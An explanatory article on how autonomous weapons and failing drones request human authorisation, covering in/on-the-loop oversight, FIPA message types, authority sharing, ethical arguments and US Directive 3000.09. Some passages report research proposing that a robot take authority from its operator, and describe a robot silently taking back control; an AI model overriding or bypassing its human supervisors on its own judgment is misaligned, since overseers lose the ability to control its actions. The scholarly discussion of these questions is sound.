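# Human authorisation of harmful choices by autonomous systems, and how machines request approval

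## What does it mean for a machine to ask for authorisation?

Some machines can choose actions that kill people or destroy things of value. An armed drone can pick a vehicle to attack, and a failing aircraft can pick where to crash. *Authorisation* is a decision, by a person with the authority to make it, that a machine may take a stated action under stated conditions. A *request for authorisation* is a message asking for that permission, sent by a machine that could act without it. A robot that could fire but asks someone to agree first is requesting authorisation, while a robot that calls someone to open a locked door is asking for help, because it can't open the door itself.

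A machine's request for authorisation may involve two people, a commander who holds authority over the mission and an operator who supervises the machine. The operator may hold part of the commander's authority, so they can approve only what the commander has delegated to them.

### The weapon and the falling drone

An armed drone searching for missile launchers might find a truck that is probably a launcher, next to a house that may have people in it. The drone can fire, follow the truck until it has better information, or fly on. Its software ranks these options by some combination of how likely the truck is to be a launcher and how many people the blast might reach. Orders do not always settle which option to choose. *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots* (Gros, Tessier and Pichevin, 2012) gives the example of a soldier who has orders to spare every civilian and to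 neutralise anyone with a weapon, and who then meets an armed civilian.

The other case comes from ETHICAA, a French research project on ethics and autonomous machines. *Towards a framework to deal with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2014) describes an unmanned aircraft that a failure forces to crash at one of two sites: an outpost where the operator's relatives are, or a small village. The operator can choose the site, leave the choice to the machine, or choose after the machine has decided. If that late choice reverses the machine's, it is an *override*. The relatives give the operator a private motive, possibly unknown to the machine, for choosing the village, so nobody can assume that the operator is impartial.

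Both machines rank options that hurt people, and both do so with incomplete information about the situation. They differ in whether doing nothing is an option. The weapon can usually hold fire. The truck may get away, and people may die later as a result, but the drone kills nobody in the meantime. US policy relies on this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time, area and other limits must break it off or get more input from an operator before continuing. Holding fire is more dangerous in some cases, such as when a gun has seconds to defend a ship against an incoming missile and the crew could die if it doesn't fire.

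If no answer arrives before the deadline, the damaged aircraft carries out its *default action*. The aircraft will crash regardless, so the default endangers either the village or the outpost, and somebody has to write it before the flight.

### Before the mission, at the moment of choice, or by veto

A commander can decide before the mission by giving *advance authorisation* for a class of actions, within limits. For example, the machine may attack launchers of a certain type inside a particular valley until noon, but must ask before attacking anything within 200 metres of a house. The extreme case is the cruise missile, which Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, class as automatic rather than autonomous because people have made all the choices before launch. Advance authorisation still works if radio contact is lost. Its weakness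 is that the commander approves a description, which the wrong truck may also fit. For the aircraft, someone could rank crash sites before take-off, with open fields first, but the ranking is little help if nobody thought about a stretch of the route where only a village and an outpost are in reach.

A person can also decide when the choice arises. The machine stops before acting and sends a request, and the operator looks at the specific truck and house involved. This requires a working communications link, an available operator, and enough time.

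The machine may instead announce what it is about to do and go ahead unless a person stops it. This power to stop the action is called a *veto*.

The familiar terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" refer to the second and third of these arrangements, a request at the moment of choice and a veto. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gave definitions that a recent law article, *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), still cites. An in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input. This last label covers only what happens after launch, so the commander may have set very detailed limits beforehand or hardly any.

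In practice, the difference between having an operator in the loop and on the loop is what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the link drops, a drone with an operator in the loop holds fire, while one with an operator on the loop fires. This distinction mostly disappears for the falling aircraft, because without an answer it still crashes, at the default site. Asking the operator for approval therefore works much like offering a veto, whatever the designer calls it.

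The labels are also less precise than they seem. In US usage, "in the loop" covers weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, including some guided missiles that steer themselves after launch. If software finds a truck and the operator presses "yes", it is not obvious whether the operator has selected a target or merely accepted one. Human Rights Watch counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. It also quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favours autonomous weapons, as writing that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Someone who watches twenty drones and has two seconds to object to each attack is on the loop by definition, but for most purposes is out of it. DiNapoli observes that finding a human place in or on the loop is reassuring,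 but it should not reassure anyone who does not also know how long the person has to respond and what the person can see.

### Asking, telling and handing over

A drone above a truck asks for authorisation when it sends the operator a message to the effect of "I will fire at the truck if you agree". Other messages can look much the same on a screen without asking for authorisation. If the drone asks whether a house is occupied, it is requesting information, because the operator supplies a fact and the software goes on choosing. The drone could also report that it has fired, or tell the operator to take the controls.

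Software engineers separated most of these messages long ago. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, published set patterns of exchange for programs that communicate with one another. Under its standards (FIPA, 2002), a program sends a *query* to ask whether a statement is true or which objects fit a description, a *request* to ask the receiver to do something, and a *propose* message to say that it will do something itself if the receiver accepts. The names can mislead, because a machine's request for authorisation is a FIPA proposal, while a FIPA request is closer to an operator's order to a machine.

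A machine can in effect request permission by asking a factual question, even if the question doesn't look like a request. Suppose a drone's rules forbid it to attack a house only if there are people inside. It asks the operator whether the house is empty, the operator says yes, and the drone fires. The operator's answer triggered the attack, though the operator may have thought the question was routine.

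Handing over control is different again, because the person then has to make the choice and perhaps do the flying. Machines can also take control back without the person noticing. In *Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010), 14 people searched for targets with a remote ground robot. While each operator was steering by hand to identify a target, the experimenters triggered a fake battery fault, and the robot started back to base. The battery icon went from green to orange, the mode indicator blinked from "manual" to "supervised", and "Return to base" appeared on the display. Ten of the 14 kept trying to identify the target. The four who understood took between 6 and 35 seconds to do so. According to the eye-tracking data, three of these ten looked at none of the signals, and two looked at both the mode indicator and the return message but still did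 not understand what had happened.

The robot had informed its operators without asking them anything. Mercier and colleagues did not test a version in which the robot asked and waited for an answer, so the experiment cannot show that operators would have noticed a question. It is still decent evidence against treating a notice on a screen as the operator's agreement.

### One request from start to finish

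In the truck example, the commander's advance authorisation covers launchers, except those within 200 metres of a house, which need someone's approval. The software stores this exception as a *constraint*, a machine-readable condition that forbids an action, requires it or makes it depend on permission. The truck is too close to the house, which triggers the request. For the aircraft, the trigger is the failure combined with the discovery that no empty ground is within reach.

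A FIPA proposal needs little more than a description of the action and an identifier for the conversation. A message to a human operator needs to include the picture, some idea of how sure the software is, and the alternatives. It also needs to give the deadline and the default action, because without them nobody can tell what will happen if the operator is slow to answer.

The machine then waits for an answer. The armed drone can circle and keep the truck in view, but the crippled aircraft keeps losing height and eventually can no longer reach the farther site. If the operator hasn't answered by then, only the nearer site is left, whatever the operator decides. The deadline therefore has to fall while the aircraft can still reach both sites, with enough margin for the turn.

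The operator may accept or reject the proposal. Under the FIPA rules, the receiver can also reply that it did not understand, which may end the exchange and void any commitments made in it. The sender can cancel, as the drone should if the truck drives off. The experimental version of the proposal standard, FIPA (2001), left out cancellation, delays between messages and exchanges that break off unexpectedly. The 2002 version added a cancellation procedure but still left out the other two. FIPA messages can carry a reply-by time, but the proposal standard has no rule for what the sender does if that time passes without a reply. The system's builder therefore has to choose a default, which can be holding fire for a weapon but has to be a place for the aircraft.

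The operator authorises a stated action under stated conditions, and those conditions may no longer hold by the time the machine fires, for example if a child walks out of the house. The software therefore has to check them again just before it acts, and stop or ask again if they are not met.

The last part of a request for authorisation is the record it leaves. Every message in a FIPA exchange carries the same conversation identifier, so the parties can pick out one exchange and review past ones, and an accepted proposal typically ends with a report on how the action went. After a death, investigators would also want the image that was on the operator's screen and the number of seconds the operator had to study it, because a log entry that reads "approved" is worth little without them.

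### Sharing authority between a robot and its operator

French researchers framed the question in roughly this way, drawing on studies of pilots and autopilots. An autopilot can disconnect without the crew noticing, so that for a while nobody is flying the aircraft. Robot designers had mostly used scales of autonomy to divide work between people and machines, beginning with the ten levels Thomas Sheridan published in 1978. Tessier and Dehais object that such scales fix each party's role at a given level and give no rules for switching between levels. They prefer to speak of authority, which always involves two parties and something that both might control.

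Under one definition, an agent has authority over a resource, with respect to another agent, if it can control the resource to the other's detriment. When either agent gains authority, the other loses the same amount. The weakest grade of authority is *access*, which means the agent can use the resource. With *pre-emptability*, it can take the resource from the other agent as soon as it needs to. With a *control guarantee*, the other agent cannot take the resource back.

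When the resource is the drone's trigger, an operator in the loop denies the drone access until they approve its use. An operator on the loop gives the drone access but keeps pre-emptability, the ability to take control back. With the operator out of the loop, the drone has a control guarantee, so the operator cannot take control from it. If both have pre-emptability, each can take control from the other indefinitely. Tessier and Dehais consider this inefficient or even dangerous, and it could be fatal in the last minute of a falling aircraft's flight.

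Before Gros and colleagues applied authority sharing to weapons, other researchers had built robots that asked their operators for support when they ran into problems. Gros and colleagues suggest that when rules conflict, the operator should get the authority, while the robot displays relevant information and acts as an "ethical handrail" that keeps the decision within the laws of war. They also want the robot to be able to take authority from an operator who is too tired or stressed to go on, or who is about to break the rules. They were preparing simulated battles that would induce operators to behave immorally, and they expected the robot to step in. Their software could not yet observe an operator, so they used evaluations of actions that they had fixed in advance. The two proposals are in tension, because the operator gets the decision when the rules conflict, but the robot then checks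 that decision against rules.

The ETHICAA project, funded by the French national research agency, studied such disagreements. Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2015), in *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems*, distinguish conflicts inside one agent, between an agent and the principles of the system it belongs to, between an agent and a person, and among several agents. They hold that there is no right way to manage any of them, and list some possible moves: delay the decision, delegate it, give up a goal, or look for new data. While the aircraft is falling, there is no time to delay or look for new data, and delegation gives the choice to someone with family at the outpost. *Human-robot systems facing ethical conflicts* (2015) sets out an experiment on how operators behave when a robot seems able to make moral decisions. Belloni and colleagues ask whether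 the machine may take the choice away from such an operator or should explain the conflict and negotiate, but leave the question open.

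## Why should a person decide who is harmed?

Whether a machine may take a choice away from its operator depends on why the operator should have that choice. Weapons already kill people whom no human selected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a 2024 attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which ten autonomous drones flew into a field chosen by people and used software to select the soldiers to attack. They killed at least two, probably the first people to die in this way. Autonomous drones also killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

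### Dignity

The argument from dignity holds that every life has worth, and that anyone who kills must take that worth into account. Software cannot do this because it does not understand what a life is worth. A weapon that chooses its own victims therefore wrongs them, even if they are enemy soldiers whom a human soldier could lawfully shoot. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a version of this argument that applies regardless of outcomes, even if using such weapons leads to fewer deaths.

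But a lot of ordinary killing in war fails the same test. An artillery crew shelling a map square knows nothing about the people in it. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, describes American "signature strikes", in which drone crews attack unidentified people for behaviour that matches a pattern. A person orders these strikes, but the victims are still killed because they fit a description. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human soldier does the killing. They ask whether the objections to autonomous weapons differ from those to long-range weapons that people guide.

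Heller (2023) goes further, arguing that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons relies on an idealised soldier who sees the world accurately and understands it rationally. He also rejects the claim that a decision to kill requires someone who suffers over it and risks sacrifice, a standard few drone operators would meet anyway. A reply, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), argues that critics don't need to believe in human goodness. It says the laws of war were made for people with human capacities and limits, so they may not fit a machine, and that replacing the human decision-maker matters even if the machine doesn't "decide" in a human sense. That is a fair point about the law, but it doesn't explain what the victim loses.

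A defender of the dignity argument can consistently accept the comparison and condemn signature strikes too, but doing so raises the standard for human approval. An operator who approves an attack on a truck without thinking about who is inside has not given those people the consideration that the argument requires.

### Judgement that nobody can write down

Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, imagines soldiers who burst into a room looking for an insurgent and see several children running at them with knives. If the village is Sikh, the soldiers may know that Sikhs often wear a symbolic dagger, and they may see from the way the children run that they are playing. A rule about armed people approaching at speed would misjudge this situation, and so would most revisions of that rule.

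Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that a machine cannot fight justly on its own. Fighting justly takes moral judgement, they reason, and a machine has only rules, which cannot capture that judgement. *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a commentary on their work, calls this the anti-codifiability objection. Utilitarians, Kantians and virtue theorists agree on little else, but they have all supported its main premise by holding that someone still has to judge whether a principle applies to the case at hand. Bellaby adds that someone programming a machine would have to choose among Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and the just war tradition, which yield very different criteria. Even the law that grew out of just war theory is arguably not detailed enough to turn into a program.

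The weak premise in this argument is that a machine can only follow written rules. Programs that learn from examples don't work from a list that somebody wrote, so the difficulty of putting judgement into rules doesn't prove that they will decide worse than people, which has to be tested. A current language model can explain what a Sikh dagger is, but it is harder to recognise in two seconds, from a poor picture, that someone appears armed because they are carrying one.

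Pfaff also describes a real case in which software missed the relevant fact. Some American units in Iraq used a program that recommended the safest route for convoys based on past attacks. It recommended a road to one convoy, and an attack there killed soldiers. The road had been among the most dangerous in the area, so convoys had stopped using it, which left no recent attacks to record. Anyone who had driven there the year before could have explained why the data showed none.

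But that person would have to be the one who approves the route. An operator who sees only the machine's picture and score has no better access to the context than the machine does. The argument from judgement therefore supports asking people who know more than the machine, at the time the choice arises. This is hard to reconcile with advance authorisation. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) reports growing agreement that people may exercise their judgement before a weapon is deployed. But if nobody can write the judgement down for a machine, a commander can't put all of it into a mission order either. The commander can still confine the machine to places where little judgement is needed, such as open sea.

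### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would object even to a weapon that always made the right decision. The just war tradition asks soldiers to fight with the right intention, and acting for a reason requires an attitude towards that reason, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act. They argue that software has no such attitudes, so its attacks lack the right intention that a just killing requires, even when every target is lawful.

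They support this with two imagined soldiers. One is a sociopath who obeys the laws of war but cannot be moved by moral reasons. The other is a racist who kills only lawful targets but enjoys killing them because of their ethnicity. Most people would not want an army to recruit either of them as a matter of policy, although neither breaks a rule. The racist is a poor comparison because he has bad reasons, while the machine has none. The sociopath is closer, but part of the unease about him surely comes from the suspicion that he'll do something terrible when nobody is watching. If that suspicion explains the intuition, the example is about reliability rather than moral reasons.

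The three philosophers accept that other considerations can outweigh their objection, for instance if autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They consider a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. Their argument counts against such a mine because, unlike an ordinary one, it would choose whom to kill, and would do so without the right reasons. But they accept that it would be better at sparing civilians.

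### What changes when an algorithm chooses

Linda Eggert, another philosopher, asks what changes besides the numbers when harming is "autonomised", meaning that an algorithm decides whether to harm and whom. Remote control does not count, because a person makes the decision.

Her analysis begins with rights. Ordinarily, someone who kills an innocent person breaches a duty and so violates that person's right to life. A machine has no duties. Its designer or commander may have breached one, but if the system acts independently enough, there may be no human breach that accounts for the death. Eggert considers three ways to deal with this and rejects them all:

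- The death could be bad luck, like a lightning strike. But the victim seems to have been wronged, and the family seems to have a claim to redress.
- A right could be violated without any breach of duty, as Judith Jarvis Thomson once held. Then a falling boulder could violate rights too.
- Programmers could make the machine behave as though it had duties. It would still not know that it was under any constraint, and it would not be doing the right thing because it was right.

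The machine in the last case lacks what Eggert calls moral receptiveness. People who have it can see the moral features of a situation and reason about conflicts between them, and they want to get the answer right. Moral receptiveness also makes some decisions hard, as Eggert thinks they should be.

She also denies that a machine should simply follow the rules that bind a person in the same position. A terrified soldier who shoots a civilian by mistake may have a partial excuse that a machine cannot have, so the rules for autonomous weapons should be stricter than those for soldiers. A private person may refuse to die to save five strangers, but a state has to value its citizens' lives equally, so it may have to forbid a self-driving car from favouring its passenger, even where the passenger would be allowed to put their own life first.

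Eggert considers the case of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Many people think this is wrong, although they would divert the trolley onto a track where it kills one person. The push may be wrong partly because the person doing it uses someone as a means. A robot has no intentions of that kind, so an act that is forbidden to a person might become permissible when a robot does it. That would be absurd, and Eggert suggests avoiding it by writing the machine's limits in terms of the victims' rights ("never kill civilians") rather than anyone's motives. Motives also complicate the investigation of an attack. If a weapon destroys a factory and kills the people beside it, an investigator needs to know whether the software was targeting the factory or the people, and may have no way to find out.

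Eggert concludes that people owe it to one another not to hand such decisions to something that cannot want to do right, just as they would not appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge. Like the right-reasons argument, this consideration has to be weighed against others. She thinks it would be fetishistic to prefer more deaths just so that someone could be at fault for them, which limits how much the responsibility gap can count. She also leaves open exactly which decisions call for moral receptiveness, though sentencing criminals may and sorting recycling does not.

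Eggert's analysis supplies a good reason for machines to ask for approval. When an operator approves an attack, someone with duties has decided on it, so the victim's right binds somebody. Eggert assumes for the sake of argument that the machine's agency is its own. Someone might reject that assumption because a drone is a tool and nobody entrusts a judgement to a tool, and they will find less to worry about.

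### The case for letting the machine decide

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin (2010) argues that robots may come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He gives six reasons. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure what it is looking at. Its sensors may eventually outdo human senses. It can work without fear or anger. It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of bending new information to fit what one already believes. Arkin counts this habit among the likely causes of the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot can also combine more information than a soldier can in the same time. Finally, a robot serving alongside soldiers could record abuses they commit, and its presence might deter some abuses.

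Arkin contrasts this with the poor record of human troops, citing a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Some 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

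If robots could make these choices better than people, requiring a human decision would cause avoidable deaths. Arkin writes in a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, that there might then be a moral requirement to use them. He points out that Human Rights Watch, which wants autonomous weapons banned, has asserted a moral imperative to use precision-guided munitions in cities. None of the arguments above refutes this. Someone who believes that a machine's choice insults its victims has to be willing to tell a family that their child died because a person had to make the decision, when a machine would not have fired.

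Arkin's evidence, however, is about soldiers. His claim about robots was a forecast, and he listed the unsolved problems himself, including how to tell combatants from civilians and how to turn the laws of war into something a machine can use. In the later essay he supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and wants robots used only in narrow situations, alongside soldiers, with a human always responsible. Bo, replying to Heller, disputes the whole "humans vs. AWS" comparison and the promise of unprecedented accuracy that goes with it. The drones at Bakhmut also give Arkin little support, since Kokhanovskyy's account of how they work, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", does not describe careful discrimination.

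Removing emotion would probably remove some good behaviour along with the bad. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, of whom only 15 percent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 percent had the opportunity. If that figure is right, something held most of them back that a robot would lack. *Crimes of Dispassion* notes that colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide involved systematic violence. A machine without emotion can still carry out orders motivated by hatred.

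More importantly, the operator of a drone that asks permission may be thousands of kilometres away and in no danger, unlike a frightened soldier on the ground. If the drone can fire only when it proposes an attack and a person agrees, approval can only remove attacks that the same drone would have made alone, so even an angry operator can't add a target. Approval can still lead to deaths if the operator refuses or delays an attack that would have saved someone, as when a missile is approaching a ship, or if designers let the software propose more doubtful targets because a person will be checking. Arkin's argument is strong against leaving soldiers to choose targets unaided and against requiring approval when seconds matter, but much weaker against letting a person refuse a less urgent attack, such as one on a parked truck.

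### One decision in Khowst

Ramos (2026) describes such a decision in *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to engage. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

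Ramos still thinks a person should make such decisions. He accepts that software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he argues that in close ground combat, soldiers infer intent while machines compute probabilities. A child crouching by a road, for example, could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

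His story doesn't support that conclusion as well as he suggests. Taken alone, it is an example of human judgement failing, under good conditions by the standards of war. It doesn't favour machines either, since a weapon working from the same mistaken reports might well have fired too. The case shows that a trained and experienced person can authorise an attack on the wrong people even when several apparently independent reports agree, but a single case can't provide an error rate for humans or machines. It matters in practice because an operator whose screen shows only the evidence for an attack is in the same position as Ramos, who had plenty of confirmation and nothing that pointed the other way.

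### From targets to crash sites

A damaged drone that has to come down on a village or an outpost can kill people whose deaths nobody intends. So can the machine that attacks the truck, because a family is in the house beside it. The drone's lack of a target therefore doesn't by itself rule out arguments about killing. The relevant arguments are the ones that apply to bystanders.

The German Federal Constitutional Court considered human dignity in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, which declared void a law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The law let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. Only the defence minister, or the minister's deputy, could give the order. The court ruled against the law partly because the constitution limits the use of the military inside Germany, and partly because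 shooting down innocent passengers to save people on the ground treats the passengers as mere objects. The judges rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because a person's dignity has the same protection however long they have left to live, and because nobody could be sure that the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had told the court that any view of the hijackers' aims would usually remain speculative until the end.

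The ruling is often useful to people who argue from dignity, but it doesn't favour human choice over machine choice. The law already required a senior human being to authorise the attack and the court still found a violation, so dignity in this sense limits what anybody may authorise.

It also gives the villagers less protection than the passengers. The state would have killed the passengers as a means of saving others. The villagers' deaths would save nobody, since the people at the outpost would be just as safe if the village were empty. The Federal Constitutional Court treated people under falling debris in a similar way. It held that attacking an aircraft that was unmanned or carried only attackers would not violate dignity or the right to life, though it struck the law down for these cases too, because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The court said the danger to people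 below still had to be considered in each case, and it noted advice against shooting when debris was certain to harm people in a densely populated area. This is a duty to weigh the risk to bystanders, and a machine might be able to do part of it. The ruling also concerned operations outside a state of war, so it does not settle what may be done to the truck.

The court left open how criminal law would judge a minister who gave the order anyway. Lawyers distinguish a justification, which makes an act lawful, from an excuse, which leaves the act wrong but spares the person who did it. A pilot who panics might have an excuse, but someone who calmly chooses a default crash site months before any crash can't.

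The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio starts from that distinction in a 2017 study of driverless cars. He looks at necessity, the defence in English and American law for someone who does harm to avoid other harm. If necessity were only an excuse for people whose will had given way, no program could rely on it. Courts have sometimes treated it as a justification, though rarely for killing. In 1884 an English court convicted Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who had killed a companion for food, although he was probably dying. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die. Without the operation both would have died within months. The weaker twin's dependence on her sister endangered them both, and judges had examined the facts and given permission beforehand. Necessity is easier to establish for damage to property,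 as in *Ruiz v Forman* (1974), where a lorry driver escaped liability for damaging someone's property to avoid a collision.

Santoni de Sio infers that programmers may, and perhaps must, sacrifice property to save people, but must not write a program that systematically steers vehicles into people who would otherwise have been safe. On this view, a drone that is already falling towards the outpost should not turn towards the village, because the villagers are outsiders to the accident. This reasoning gives no answer if the drone is gliding and can reach either place equally well, because neither group is more involved than the other. *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* objects more broadly that Santoni de Sio's answer is not one that people could accept despite their moral disagreements, which was the reason for turning to the law.

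Eggert's argument about authority is stronger. Judges approved the twins' operation in advance, and he thinks a public body, preferably an elected one, should likewise decide how vehicles choose whom to hit. Private people might abuse such a power or stretch it to doubtful cases. An official procedure can check the facts more reliably and settle a question on which citizens disagree. These reasons count against letting an operator with relatives at the outpost choose the crash site. The operator might be forgiven for saving them as a private person, but by Eggert's reasoning about the state, an official drone is not allowed to favour them. The case for asking the operator rests on judgement, because the operator may know something that the people who wrote the default did not, for instance that the village was evacuated that morning.

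## What do law and military policy require?

No treaty in force requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon, but the general laws of war still apply. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it turns out not to be. Customary law puts a similar duty on countries that never joined the protocol, such as the United States.

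These duties fall on people, but they don't specify how long before a strike a person must decide. A commander who sends a drone into a valley to destroy missile launchers has arguably decided on the attack hours before the drone finds a particular launcher. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, accepts that existing law covers autonomous weapons. But according to its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, that law leaves questions open, and governments disagree about which limits follow from it. More specific requirements come mainly from each country's military policy.

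### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. It binds only American forces and officials. The Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress, but a statute requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If an operator is watching and can stop it, the weapon is still autonomous, but the directive calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may do nearly everything else, including finding possible targets, showing them to the operator, choosing when to fire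 and steering the missile.

A "specific group" means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not a model of tank. If an operator picks out the truck and the drone attacks only that, the drone is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the commander has approved attacks on any launcher of a certain type in the valley, the approval covers a class of targets, and a drone that acts on it by itself is autonomous. A drone that can work either way needs the approvals for autonomous weapons, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode.

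The categories depend partly on what people intend. Some homing missiles find their target only after launch, but the directive still classes them as semi-autonomous if operators use tactics that maximise the chance that the missile's seeker will detect only the selected targets. Such a missile could hit the wrong target and still count as semi-autonomous.

Designers of both kinds of weapon must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment here means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander can make all of these decisions before launch.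 Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 text, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive requires anyone who authorises or operates these weapons to follow the *rules of engagement*, a military force's orders on when and how it may use force in a given operation. A commander's rules can be stricter than the directive and require approval of every strike. Armed forces often keep these rules secret, so an outsider who has read the directive may still not know whether a particular drone needs approval to strike.

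### Approval for the weapon, and when it must stop or ask

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons, but not each strike. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development begins and again before the forces receive the weapon, though one of the under secretaries is different the second time. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. After the second approval, the weapon can make any number of attacks without going back to them, unless someone changes its software, missions, surroundings or targets so much that the approval no longer covers it.

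The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review, including ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision and similar defences for bases and uncrewed vehicles. These exemptions cover only *materiel* targets (equipment), so a supervised weapon that selects people as targets still needs the review. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

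Semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects each target, are also exempt from the senior review, which gives manufacturers a reason to build in a request for authorisation. The directive requires a screen that trained operators can readily understand and that distinguishes their actions from the machine's. It does not specify a minimum time for looking at a target or how much an operator must know before a "yes" counts as selecting one.

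The directive also requires a weapon to break off an attack, or get further input from an operator, when it can't finish the attack within its intended limits.

Suppose the commander has allowed attacks on launchers in the valley until noon. At 11.50 the drone finds one on open ground and may fire without contacting anyone. If it is still following another at noon, it has to give up the attack or ask for permission. The same applies if a launcher drives out of the valley. The commander can also exclude the area within 200 metres of any house, but the directive doesn't add that limit if the commander forgets it. The rule therefore requires the drone to give up or ask only where its existing permission runs out, and assumes that it may attack on its own within those limits.

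The weapon also does not have to be able to request approval. It can comply by breaking off the attack, so a drone with no working radio meets the requirement if it reliably does so at noon.

The directive offers little help with the falling aircraft. It covers armed drones but not unarmed aircraft, and its provisions on failure are meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as uses of force against the wrong people or objects. A crash after an engine failure is probably not a use of force in that sense, so the directive leaves open who should choose between the village and the outpost.

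### The 2026 rewrite and the bills in Congress

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the purpose was to keep up with fast-changing AI, as part of a wider push to adopt AI faster. The directive had never before had a fixed schedule for revision, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

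The 90 days ended on 3 September. DefenseScoop reported the order in June, so its account does not cover the outcome. The provisions described above date from January 2023, and a new text would replace them.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to the defense secretary a week after the order. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could also provoke such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had rushed into service. This practical argument for careful approval doesn't depend on any view about dignity or moral judgement.

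Analysts also disagree about whether the directive's categories still work. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole "kill chain", the process from finding a target to striking it. That would address a real weakness, because a person may choose a target from a list that software has already narrowed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours an update.

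*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. The bill would write the standard of appropriate human judgment and the existing review process into law. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, let operators intervene, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

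The record-keeping could matter more than the repeated phrase about judgment, because it would give investigators records to examine after a bad strike. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill does not say what human judgment would look like. The House version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. Both were committee drafts when Liang wrote, and he thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

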